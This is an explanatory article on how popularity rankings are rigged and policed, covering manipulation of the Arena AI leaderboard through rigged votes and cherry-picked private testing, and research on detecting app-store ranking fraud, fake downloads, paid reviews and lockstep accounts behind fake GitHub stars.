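Some defences make an attack much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Requiring a login makes attackers obtain many accounts, and limiting the votes per account multiplies the number they need. Rejecting repeated prompts would cost them even more, about $2.20 per prompt, because each new prompt needs its own classifier. At that price, lifting a model from fifth place to fourth would cost about $40,000, and from fifth to first about $450,000, which a company worth billions could afford but a fan couldn't.

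Model developers have the most to gain from rigging Arena votes, and they can also most easily identify their own models' answers. A developer can log everything its model writes and search the log for an answer it sees on Arena, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. Neither method requires a classifier, so the rule against repeated prompts would hardly slow the developer down.

Spotting dishonest voters by their choices works less well. Both groups tested a method that flags people whose votes differ too much from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the published ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly wrong ratings to expose people who copy them, though this would make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradict the models'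 past results, but the strongest attacks still gained about six places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a model that is better than its record.

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defences. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to block automated visitors. When the study came out in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though a careful attacker would have been hard to notice.

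### Testing many versions and publishing one

Even when visitors vote honestly, a developer can also gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under false names and withhold the results. It counted 27 versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before the Llama 4 release in spring 2025, and ten from Google between January and March.

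Suppose all the versions are equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating based on $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The highest of several scores will on average be too high by this much:

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
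| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Differences of this size can change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, with four other models in between. Two different versions that their makers rated about equally scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly states that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best of many scores is exploiting that margin. The operators have a stronger argument about the size of the gain, which they calculated as about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. They also pointed out that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. If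 a developer picks the best of 27 versions after 1,000 votes each, and the released model then gets 2,000 more, the expected excess falls from 22 points to about 7.

Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, about 50 points from 20 versions in the text of their study, though one of its summaries still gives about 100 from ten. They assumed that the versions really differ in quality, and LMArena objected that they had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily. It also argued that when versions do differ, a good benchmark should help a developer find the best one.

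The two sides partly disagree about what "best" means. Extra votes remove luck, but they don't remove a real advantage at pleasing Arena's visitors, which may not make a model more useful elsewhere. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised "to optimize for human preference", and the version people could download was different. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of Llama 4's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

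Singh and colleagues also complained that Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all the data from votes, while 83 open-weight models together got less than 30%. The imbalance matters if developers train on the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that this test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. The researchers found no academic lab doing so, perhaps because few knew they could.

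Both sides have a stake in the dispute. More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged this. Arena depends on the cooperation of the big developers. Publishing every private score would have shown how much companies gained from the practice. Singh and colleagues recommended doing so, along with limiting each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply avoided the question of cherry-picking. He argued that hidden scores also deprive people of evidence about how well each company builds models.

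### What Arena has changed

Arena adopted some of the milder proposals. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as "preliminary" until the public model collects enough new votes. In the same week, it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

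Arena did not adopt the main proposed change. Its rules as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw versions. The only limit is "our system's constraints". A developer that wants a score on the day of an early release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. The access rules are also slightly stricter. An April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required only that a model be available to the public, while the later one requires global availability.

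In May 2026 Arena started counting a new kind of vote. It had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen ones. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. Without this correction, the company bias would have helped whichever developer already had the most users on the site, even if nobody tried to cheat.

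Arena has also begun to rank agents by what happens while people use them, such as how often users have to correct them. These signals are harder to rig with a few hundred votes, but Arena has had to fix how it scores them. Its steerability score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena corrected this in September 2026. Two weeks later it changed another score, which had rewarded agents for recovering from failed commands but gave no credit to those whose commands didn't fail.

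## Detecting fraud from a product's own record

Ranking fraud is fake or paid activity meant to lift a product in a popularity list. A store that suspects an app of it already has much of the evidence in the app's daily ranks, ratings, reviews and downloads. *Discovery of ranking fraud for mobile apps* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known method for using these records. People who buy ranking fraud usually want a short stay near the top, so the method uses only data from those stays, because averaging over the app's whole life would dilute the evidence.

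### Testing an app's time at the top

The first step is to find when the app was popular. A *leading event* is an unbroken run of days on which the app ranks at or above a threshold $K^*$, which Zhu and colleagues set at 300. Events less than seven days apart form one *leading session*. An app in the top 300 from 1 to 10 May and again from 14 to 20 May therefore has one session with two events.

Next, the method divides each event into a rise, a plateau and a fall. The plateau covers the days around the app's best position, for example its time in the top ten. If the app enters the chart on day $t_a$, first reaches the plateau on day $t_b$ at rank $r_b$, is last on it on day $t_c$ at rank $r_c$, and leaves the chart on day $t_d$, the steepness of the rise and fall is

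$$\theta_1 = \arctan\frac{K^* - r_b}{t_b - t_a}, \qquad \theta_2 = \arctan\frac{K^* - r_c}{t_d - t_c}$$

Large angles are suspicious because bought downloads tend to start and stop abruptly. But taking the arctangent removes most of the difference between fast and slow climbs. An app that goes from 300th to fifth in two days has an angle of 89.6°, and one that takes 20 days has an angle of 86.1°.

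The second ranking test is for apps that rank very high very briefly. If the plateau lasts $\Delta t$ days at an average rank of $\bar r$, the score for one event is

$$\chi = \frac{K^* - \bar r}{\Delta t}$$

For a session with several events, the method averages their scores. It then fits a normal distribution to the scores of all past sessions, finds the probability $p$ that a session would score at least this high, and records $1 - p$ as the strength of the evidence.

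Suppose past sessions have a mean score of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 40. An app that spends ten days at an average rank of fifth scores 295/10 = 29.5, which is close to the mean. An app that spends two days at the same average rank scores 295/2 = 147.5. That is three standard deviations above the mean, so $p$ is about 0.00135 and the evidence is 0.9987.

A normal distribution with this invented mean and deviation puts about a quarter of all sessions below zero, but the score can't be negative. Real scores probably have a long upper tail, because a stay of one or two days makes the denominator very small. If 2% of past sessions scored 147.5 or more, the correct probability would be 0.02, about 15 times the calculated one. Even a correct $p$ measures only how rare the pattern is, so an app can score 0.9987 without anyone having cheated.

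A third ranking test counts the events in a session, since a developer may buy several short boosts in a row. The baseline is a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events. If sessions average 1.5 events, the probability that a session has five or more is about 0.019.

### Adding ratings and reviews

A 2013 version of the method used only ranks and ratings, and the 2015 version added reviews. One rating test compares the average rating during the session, $\bar R_s$, with the app's average over its whole history, $\bar R_a$:

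$$\Delta R = \frac{\bar R_s - \bar R_a}{\bar R_a}$$

An app that averages 3.2 stars overall but 4.8 during its week in the chart has a $\Delta R$ of 0.5. Another test compares the share of ratings at each star level in the two periods. It can catch a buyer who adds both five-star and one-star ratings to keep the average steady.

The method counts how often each word appears in each review and uses the counts to calculate how similar every pair of reviews is. Sellers often reuse their wording, so high average similarity is suspicious. The method also sorts the reviews into topics and checks whether the mix during the session differs from the app's usual mix.

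The seven results $\Psi_1$ to $\Psi_7$ then go into one score for the session $s$:

$$\Psi^*(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\Psi_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

The system doesn't need sessions labelled as fraudulent, because it gives more weight to tests that tend to agree with the others. It assumes that a test far from the consensus is probably unreliable. This assumption fails when several tests are wrong in the same way, as can happen when a product suddenly becomes popular for legitimate reasons.

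Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the daily top 300 free and top 300 paid apps in Apple's App Store from February 2010 to September 2012. The free charts included 9,784 apps with about 14.9 million ratings, and the paid charts 5,261 apps with about 4.6 million. Five people who knew the store well judged the sessions that competing versions of the method ranked as most suspicious, marking each as fraud, not fraud or unsure. They agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.66 to 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The version that combined ranks, ratings and reviews matched their judgements better than versions that used only one of the three.

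The judges in this evaluation saw the same kinds of records as the algorithm and had no receipts from fraud sellers, so the result shows only that the method can match experts' suspicions. If experts mistake a fad for fraud, the method gets credit for making the same mistake.

### Learning from apps that Apple removed

The store's own decisions to remove apps are another source of labels. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021) compared daily snapshots of the store from January 2019 to April 2020 and found that over a million apps had disappeared. Most were obscure, but 854 had been in the top ten of their category shortly before removal. Two researchers read the records of those 854 apps and found likely reasons for the removal of 722, including ranking fraud for 488.

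In 43% of the removed apps, more than a fifth of recent reviews had exactly the same text as another review, compared with 7% of 759 normal top-ten apps. The search terms that brought up the removed apps also changed suddenly. In a single day, a gambling app called Taste Status went from appearing in searches for fewer than ten terms to more than 7,500, most of them irrelevant to it.

A model trained on these signals had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.82, meaning that 86% of the apps it flagged were flagged correctly and that it flagged 82% of the apps it should have. It did only slightly worse with data that ended six days before the removal.

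These figures come from a sample in which roughly half the apps were bad. They imply that the model wrongly flags about one normal app in seven. Among 10,000 popular apps of which 500 deserve removal, it would catch about 410 and wrongly flag about 1,360 others, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which apps a person should examine, but not for removing apps automatically.

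### Buying fake downloads to study them

Researchers can get confirmed examples of fraud by buying it. For *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019), Dou, Li and colleagues had access to the download logs of a phone maker's Android app market. They placed a game there that ordinary users couldn't reach, so every logged download of it was fake. They ordered 55,000 downloads from four sellers at $3 to $6 per 10,000, and one seller delivered 10,000 in 12 minutes.

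From the purchases and their talks with sellers, they identified three motives for fraud:

| Buyer's aim | Method | Price per 10,000 | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the public download count | Scripts | $5 | Easy |
| Rise in the market's search ranking | Bots imitating phones | $70 | Hard |
| Raise sign-ups and retention, often to impress investors | Paid people | $1,400 | Very hard |

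All 55,000 downloads were of the cheapest kind. Two sellers clicked the download link on the market's website, and another repeatedly updated the game. Most of the downloads lacked a normal device identifier, which made them easy to filter out. The third kind, which uses paid people, barely shows up in the market's records because they download apps as ordinary users do and do the rest of their work inside the app.

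Dou and colleagues therefore built a detector for the second kind. More than 90% of the market's real downloads came from the company's own phones, and sellers said their bots couldn't imitate the flag that identifies those phones. The researchers labelled an app suspicious if more than half of its downloads lacked the flag, and normal if every download had it. From billions of records, they drew about one million downloads of suspicious apps and nine million of normal ones.

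The most informative feature was whether the device was new, probably because bots reset their identifiers after each download. The app's rating and category were the next most informative. Most suspicious apps had ratings between four and five stars, higher than normal apps, and over half were games or finance apps. The number of downloads per internet address, a common sign of bots, helped little because sellers had learned to vary the addresses. With all the features, the detector reached a precision of 0.994 and a recall of 0.992 on data from a later month.

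The labels made this task easier than real detection. Apps with some unflagged downloads but not a majority belonged to neither group, so the data excluded developers who mix some fake downloads into many real ones. All downloads of a suspicious app counted as fake, though up to half came from verified phones. An honest app popular with owners of other phone brands would also have been mislabeled.

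The interviews help explain why the trade persists. Four marketers who had bought downloads said that not every app was eligible to advertise in the market, and advertising cost more for only slightly better results. Some marketers used paid people to meet growth targets and mislead investors. Sellers charged different prices for different markets, presumably because some markets have better defences, and a few sellers operated like ordinary technology firms. Two operators from other Android markets said that fraudsters easily evaded fixed rules. They also thought a moderate number of fake downloads could help a market by making it look lively, which gives operators a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

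### How quickly stores remove fake reviews

Detecting fraud protects a chart only if it happens in time. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps that appeared in the top 1,500 of China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple eventually filtered out about 10% of the apps' 58 million reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of the filtered reviews, roughly five million, as manipulated.

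Doubling an app's manipulated five-star reviews improved its rank by 11.1%, or 82 places, within a week. Doubling its fake one-star reviews also improved its rank, by 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that customers recognise fake complaints more easily and disregard them, while the extra reviews still make the app more visible. The gains imply an average rank of about 740. For an app in tenth place, the same percentage gain would be about one position.

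The effect turned negative after about a month as Apple removed the reviews, but took up to six months to develop fully. By contrast, a chart campaign can be over in four days. Removed reviews can also reappear. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) describes accounts on Google Play that reposted their reviews hours or days after the store filtered them, in one case 37 times.

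Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company blocked close to 195 million of more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 before they appeared, and kept about 11,500 apps off the charts. For 2024, Apple (2025) reported blocking 143 million of 1.2 billion ratings and reviews and keeping 7,400 apps off the charts. The blocked share of ratings and reviews rose from 12% to 15%, which could mean more fraud, better detection or a stricter filter. Neither announcement gives an error rate.

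A filter's decisions also have limits as research data, because they omit whatever the filter missed. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) avoids this problem by starting from the sellers of fake reviews. It identifies 43 of them and compares about 60,000 fake reviews with 62 million reviews from Apple's store. The sample covers only sellers that an outsider can find.

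### An honest surge looks much the same

The Zhu method could wrongly flag an app like Focus Friend, a timer that briefly ranked above ChatGPT because of its owner's social media. Its steep rise and short plateau match the pattern the ranking tests are designed to detect, but there is no sign that anyone bought the downloads.

Assistants give the other tests plenty of chances to fail too:

| Test | Suspicious pattern | Honest cause for an assistant |
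|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall | Steep on both sides | A new model makes the news for a few days |
| Plateau | High rank, short stay | Curious people try it and leave |
| Events per session | Repeated short peaks | A series of feature launches |
| Average rating | Higher than usual | A much better model |
| Rating mix | Unlike the app's history | New users with different expectations |
| Review similarity | Many near-identical texts | Thousands of people write "best AI app" |
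| Review topics | Sudden change | Everyone is discussing the new image generator |

Dou and colleagues also found that some apps with suspicious bursts of downloads were in the middle of a promotion, and that Google searches for their names had risen too. Song et al. (2019), who trained a detector of rating manipulation, noted that a price cut can also cause a legitimate surge.

The method can also miss fraud. ChatGPT stays near the top of the charts for long periods, so its plateau scores are tiny whatever its developer does. Steady monthly purchases by an established assistant would produce no steep rise or fall, and fake messages or sign-ins on the web wouldn't appear in an app store's record.

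### Telling news from purchases

Other records can help separate a news-driven surge from a bought one, though each signal has an innocent exception or a way around it:

| Signal | News-driven surge | Bought surge | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Downloads fall at night | Bots work around the clock | Paid people sleep too |
| Searches for the name | Rise with downloads | Stay flat | Ordinary advertising raises both |
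| Visits to the website | Rise with app installs | Stay flat | Some offers work only in the app |
| Countries | Follow news coverage and language | Cluster where the workers are, or in the chart the buyer wants | An honest launch may cover one country |
| Retention | Declines gradually | Collapses at once or when payment ends | Fads lose users quickly |

Low retention can be a sign of bought installs, but apps with real users can have it too. When Farooqi and colleagues bought installs for the voice-memo app, almost nobody was still using it a day later. OpenAI's Sora also lost most of its users within a month, even though millions of people had wanted to try it.

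Developers can buy high retention as well. Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 paid promoters for *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* and described "retention installs", in which the seller keeps an app on the phone for an agreed time. The shape of the retention curve is then more informative than its level. Suppose a developer pays 10,000 people to sign in every day for a week. Perhaps 95% are active on day 7 and 3% on day 8. A group that came because of a news story might go from 18% to 17% between the same days. A store that checks only day-7 retention would rate the paid group higher.

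Website visits are especially useful for checking an assistant's app downloads, because most assistants can also run in a browser and someone selling app installs has no reason to fake visits. If a story about a new model doubles app downloads, it should also increase website visits. The comparison fails when a company promotes only its app, as in a deal with a phone operator, but such deals are usually public.

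Combining signals helps a lot if they are independent. Among 10,000 apps, the removal model would flag 410 bad ones and 1,360 normal ones, so about 23% of its flags would be right. If a second signal appears in 80% of those bad apps and 10% of those normal ones, requiring both signals leaves about 328 bad apps and 136 normal ones, and about 70% of the flags are right. But a seller that offers downloads, reviews and retention as one package can fake several signals at once.

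Outsiders also lack most of this information. They can see ranks, ratings, reviews and search trends, but the store or the developer holds the data on installs by hour, device history and retention, and data firms can only estimate some of it. A journalist who sees an assistant jump to third place usually can't tell that day whether the rise came from news coverage or was bought. Checking again a month later, once any payments have probably stopped, will rule out some explanations.

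Purchased installs are hardest to detect when they coincide with a real surge. Suppose a launch brings an assistant 300,000 genuine users in four days, and its developer buys another 60,000 installs at the same time. Searches, website visits and the mix of countries all look normal because the launch was real. If 20% of the genuine users and none of the purchased ones remain a month later, overall retention is 16.7%, which would not look unusual. Finding the purchased installs requires examining the individual accounts and what else they installed.

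## Detecting accounts that act together

Someone who sells fake popularity needs many accounts, because most platforms count each account only once per product. To deliver 1,000 likes on Facebook, a seller must control 1,000 accounts. According to *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), Facebook's defences against phishing, malware and fake sign-ups made accounts hard to get, so sellers reused them for one customer after another. Customers also expect prompt delivery.

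When a seller reuses accounts under a deadline, the pattern shows up only when the records of several products are compared. If a seller uses the same 1,000 accounts for ten customers, ten unrelated businesses gain the same 1,000 fans, each within a few days. Real fans of one band may like five of the same Pages (Facebook's public profiles for businesses and celebrities), but they rarely all like each Page in the same week. Lockstep behaviour is this pattern of many accounts acting on the same set of items within the same short time windows.

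### Three accounts and three projects

The version of the definition used by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, has four settings. A group of accounts $U$ and a set of projects $R$ are in lockstep if there are at least $n$ accounts and $m$ projects, and if at least a share $\rho$ of $n$ accounts starred each project within some period of length $\Delta t$. If $\tau(u,r)$ is the time at which account $u$ starred project $r$, then

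$$|U| \ge n,\quad |R| \ge m,\quad \forall r \in R\ \exists t_r:\ \big|\{u \in U : t_r \le \tau(u,r) \le t_r + \Delta t\}\big| \ge \rho n$$

Take $n = 3$, $m = 3$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta t = 30$ days. Half of three is 1.5, so each project needs stars from at least two of the three accounts within 30 days:

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 March | 10 May | – |
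| Account B | 5 March | – | 2 July |
| Account C | 20 June | 12 May | 20 July |

A and B starred X two days apart, A and C starred Y two days apart, and B and C starred Z 18 days apart, so the group is in lockstep. If C had starred Z on 20 August, 49 days after B, only X and Y would qualify, one short of the three projects required.

Each project has its own window, so a seller can't avoid detection by leaving the accounts idle between customers. No two accounts in the table acted together more than once, so comparing accounts in pairs would have found nothing. But three people with similar interests could easily produce this table by chance, so real detectors require far larger groups.

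Facebook's version applies $\rho$ to each account instead, so every account must match a given share of the Pages. GitHub's rule, as written, lets idle accounts into the group. For example, if 25 accounts star the same ten projects together, adding any 25 other accounts gives a group of 50 in which half acted together.

### How CopyCatch searches

No known method finds every such group exactly in a reasonable time on data as large as Facebook's. CopyCatch, the algorithm that Beutel and colleagues built there, starts from random likes and improves each guess:

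1. Pick one like at random and note the Page and the time.
2. Collect the users who liked that Page at about that time.
3. Add other Pages that many of these users also liked at about the same time as each other, until there are $m$ Pages.
4. Drop users who match too few of the Pages, move each Page's window to the average time of the remaining likes, and swap in any Pages that fit better.
5. Repeat step 4 until the group stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

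Most starting points reveal no suspicious group because most likes are honest, so Facebook searched from a thousand or more at once. In a test on 3.3 billion likes, Beutel and colleagues ran the search 20 times. After the eleventh run, an average of only 13% of the users caught in each run were new. The search had therefore found most of the groups it could find, though these may not account for most of the fraud.

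The researchers also examined 22 randomly chosen groups by hand and found that all of them involved deceit. With a sample that small, the true precision could still be as low as about 87%. Five groups consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 consisted of real people's accounts, exploited through malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Facebook removed some of the recent likes made by users in these groups and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, so the penalty fell mostly on people whose accounts someone else had misused.

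A seller of likes who knows the detection rule still has to deliver them slowly. Suppose Facebook flags any 20 accounts that all like the same five Pages, if the 20 likes on each Page fall within one week. The real settings are secret, so these numbers are only an illustration. A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers can use every account on the first four Pages. On any of the other 96 Pages, a twentieth like within a week would complete a flagged group, so those Pages can get only 19 likes each. The seller can deliver 5,824 likes at once instead of 100,000, and can then add fewer than three a day to each of the 96 Pages.

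A cleverer seller could do better, but finding the best strategy is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. Nobody had solved it in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote their paper.

### The market for GitHub stars

GitHub stars are a good test of these methods because anyone can see which account starred which project and when. In July 2024, He and colleagues found people selling stars through a Google search. The cheapest seller charged $0.10 a star and promised delivery within a week, while others promised it within hours or instantly. The most expensive in their list charged $1.62 and took 7 to 30 days, perhaps because slow delivery is harder to detect.

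Developers can also trade stars with each other on exchange sites, or offer gifts to people who star a project. The team behind OceanBase, a Chinese database, offered such gifts in 2021, and its chief technology officer apologised. GitHub's rules forbid all of these practices, and He and colleagues count all the resulting stars as fake, although stars given for gifts are bought from real people rather than fabricated.

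Startups buy stars because some investors treat them as evidence that a product is viable. Some programmers buy them to improve their CVs, and criminals buy them to make malware look trustworthy.

### Six million suspected fake stars

StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, analyzed 326 million GitHub stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Its low-activity test flags accounts that starred one project and took at most one other action, on the same project and the same day. Its lockstep test uses CopyCatch to find groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, where each project got stars from at least half of the 50 accounts within 30 days.

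An honest newcomer might star one project and never return, so the low-activity test counts such stars only on projects with at least 50 of them, a common minimum order for fake stars. The lockstep test found 4.93 million suspected fake stars and the low-activity test found 1.06 million, for a total of 6.0 million across 26,254 projects.

Some of these projects had probably not bought any stars. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so He and colleagues added a filter. It kept only projects that had at least one month in which suspected fakes numbered more than 50 and made up over half of the new stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up over 10% of all the project's stars. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The headline figure of six million therefore includes more than two million stars that the researchers don't attribute to a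 campaign.

The problem grew quickly in 2024. In July, 3,499 projects had campaigns, nearly 17% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

He and colleagues thought it unethical to buy fake stars, so they measured StarScout's recall on a known malware campaign with 847 projects and 15,672 accounts. StarScout flagged 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. The campaign was large, so recall may well be lower for a startup that buys a few hundred stars from a careful seller.

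The researchers couldn't measure precision directly. They checked how many of the flagged projects and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub, and compared them with random samples:

| Flagged by | Projects gone, before the filter | Projects gone, after the filter | Accounts gone, before the filter | Accounts gone, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 14% | 79% | 19% | 72% |
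| Lockstep | 82% | 91% | 23% | 49% |
| Either test | 70% | 90% | 19% | 57% |
| Random comparison | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

The difference between 90% and 5% is strong evidence that something was wrong with most of the flagged projects. It doesn't prove that their owners bought stars, because GitHub may have removed many of the projects for other reasons. The projects' names often suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise.

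### AI projects among the survivors

The remaining 1,783 projects were still online, and many look like real software. He and colleagues sorted three groups of them by subject: the 78 that had reached GitHub's Trending page, the 229 with links from public package registries, and a random sample of 299 others. Projects about AI and language models made up 32% of the Trending group, more than any other category, compared with 16% of the registry group and 15% of the random sample. Many were code for academic papers or products from AI startups.

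AI is one of the main fields in which apparently legitimate projects have suspicious stars. But the evidence against any one of these projects is weaker than the overall figures suggest, because the deletion rate supports only the accusations against projects that were deleted.

To find out whether bought stars attract real ones, the researchers modelled each project's real stars in month $t$ using its real and fake stars in earlier months:

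$$\begin{aligned}\ln \text{real}_t ={}& 0.364\ln \text{real}_{t-1} + 0.148\ln \text{real}_{t-2} + 0.097\ln \text{all real}_{t-3}\\ &+ 0.074\ln \text{fake}_{t-1} + 0.029\ln \text{fake}_{t-2} - 0.045\ln \text{all fake}_{t-3} + \dots\end{aligned}$$

The "all" terms are running totals, and the omitted terms account for fixed differences between projects and between months. In the model, which has 12,738 observations, 1% more real stars in one month is associated with 0.36% more real stars in the next, while 1% more fake stars is associated with only 0.07% more real stars.

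Suppose two similar projects each gain about 100 real stars a month, and one buys 100 stars while the other buys 200. Ignoring knock-on effects, the project that bought 200 can expect about five more real stars than the other in the next month, about two more in the month after, and about three fewer in each later month. By the fifth month, it can expect to have gained fewer real stars in total.

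He et al. conclude that bought stars help for less than two months and are a liability after that. They caution that their model doesn't prove causation. An inexperienced developer may both buy stars and neglect the project, which would produce the same later decline. The short-lived benefit is roughly consistent with the experiment by Shen et al., in which bought stars brought no extra activity to new packages.

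The estimates cover only attention from other GitHub users, not from investors. A founder who buys stars the week before meeting an investor may not care about their effect in the third month.

### Groups of paid reviewers

CopyCatch starts from individual likes, but Chen, He and colleagues started from products in *Toward Detecting Collusive Ranking Manipulation Attackers in Mobile App Markets* (2017), because comparing every pair of reviewers in a store with hundreds of millions of users would take too long. In March and April 2016 they tracked 6,651 apps in Apple's Chinese store that had moved sharply in the charts, and kept the 461 that had moved more than 150 places in a day on at least four days.

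Next, they compared every pair of the 461 apps and linked those whose reviews, ratings or chart positions jumped at about the same times. This linked 2,484 of 106,030 pairs. After merging overlapping groups, they had seven clusters of at least 20 apps. They then searched each cluster for groups of at least 20 people who had all reviewed the same three or more apps. The largest group with six apps in common had 327 people. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since an earlier study of 553,005 reviewers found that only 0.012% of pairs of reviewers had rated even three of the same apps.

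Chen and colleagues had no confirmed cases to test their method against. Most of the reviewers they flagged had reviewed over 50 apps, but this is weak support because the method selects people who review many apps. The flagged reviewers also nearly always gave five stars, and some of their comments had nothing to do with the app, which is stronger evidence. Apple had also removed five of the apps.

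These groups were probably made up of real people. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple's account checks had made bots difficult to use, so sellers recruited paid reviewers through chat groups on QQ and WeChat. Looking for shared reviews can catch such groups even though they would pass a check that each account belongs to a person.

### Hiding among popular accounts

Fake accounts can disguise themselves by also following celebrities or reviewing bestsellers. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, designed an algorithm called FRAUDAR to make this useless. It scores a set $S$ of accounts and their targets by

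$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

where the sum covers every link from an account $i$ in the set to a target $j$ in the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of links to that target. The logarithm gives less weight to links to popular targets, because it isn't suspicious for a million people to follow the same singer.

Suppose 100 fake accounts all follow the same 50 customers, who have no other followers. The set has 150 members and 5,000 links, each with a weight of 0.215 (using natural logarithms), so its score is about 7.2. If every fake account also follows 500 celebrities, the score stays at 7.2, because the celebrities are outside the set and the customers' follower counts haven't changed. A simpler test, the share of each account's links that go to the 50 customers, would drop from 100% to 9%.

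To look for the set with the highest score, FRAUDAR starts with every account and target, repeatedly removes the least suspicious one, and keeps the highest-scoring set it encounters. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set always scores at least half as high as the best possible set.

In a 2009 copy of Twitter's network with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of all possible links to a set of 4,313 others. Hooi and colleagues examined a random sample of the followers without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They judged that 57% looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of random accounts. Many of the flagged accounts had posted advertisements for services that sell followers.

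Real popularity hides fraud better than camouflage does. If each of the 50 customers in the example also had 10,000 genuine followers, each link's weight would fall to 0.108 and the score would halve to 3.6. An established assistant that buys a few fake reviews is therefore much harder to catch than an unknown one that buys the same number.

### Slower and more lifelike accounts

A seller can avoid StarScout's lockstep test by never giving any project more than 24 stars in 30 days, but an order for 500 stars would then take 21 months, too long for customers who want a quick boost. It is easier to have each team of accounts serve customers less often. He and colleagues searched about six months of stars at a time, so a team of 50 accounts that served one customer a month would star only six projects in that period, fewer than the ten the test requires.

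Sellers can also make accounts look busier. About 15% of the accounts in the GitHub campaigns had a realistic mix of activity, including uploaded code. The researchers think some of this activity was artificial, but they couldn't tell whether some other profiles were real. One malicious project looked like machine-learning code for six months before its owner added a link to malware. A year later it still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars.

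Raters who mix paid work with their own use are the hardest to detect. Rahman and colleagues found that some paid raters on Google Play had ways around Google's verification checks and used its fraud detection to their advantage. Of 1,164 accounts that 39 raters had shown they controlled, 90% were still active a year later.

Devices can reveal what accounts conceal. Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues (2021), in *RacketStore*, asked both paid raters and ordinary users to install an app that recorded which accounts and apps were on their phones and how they used them. The researchers recruited 587 paid raters through Facebook groups, and ordinary users through Instagram advertisements. Their project's slides, *SaTC CORE Small Deconstructing and Neutralizing Search Rank Fraud*, report large differences:

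| | Paid raters | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 28.9 | 2.9 |
| Reviews written | 208.9 | 1.9 |
| Days from installing an app to reviewing it | 10.4 | 85.1 |

A store that can identify the phone behind each account can count 29 accounts on one phone as a single reviewer, even when they post at different times. This works less well for someone who reviews from their own phone with one or two accounts. According to the slides, such workers don't fit the usual assumptions about bursts of reviews and accounts acting in lockstep.

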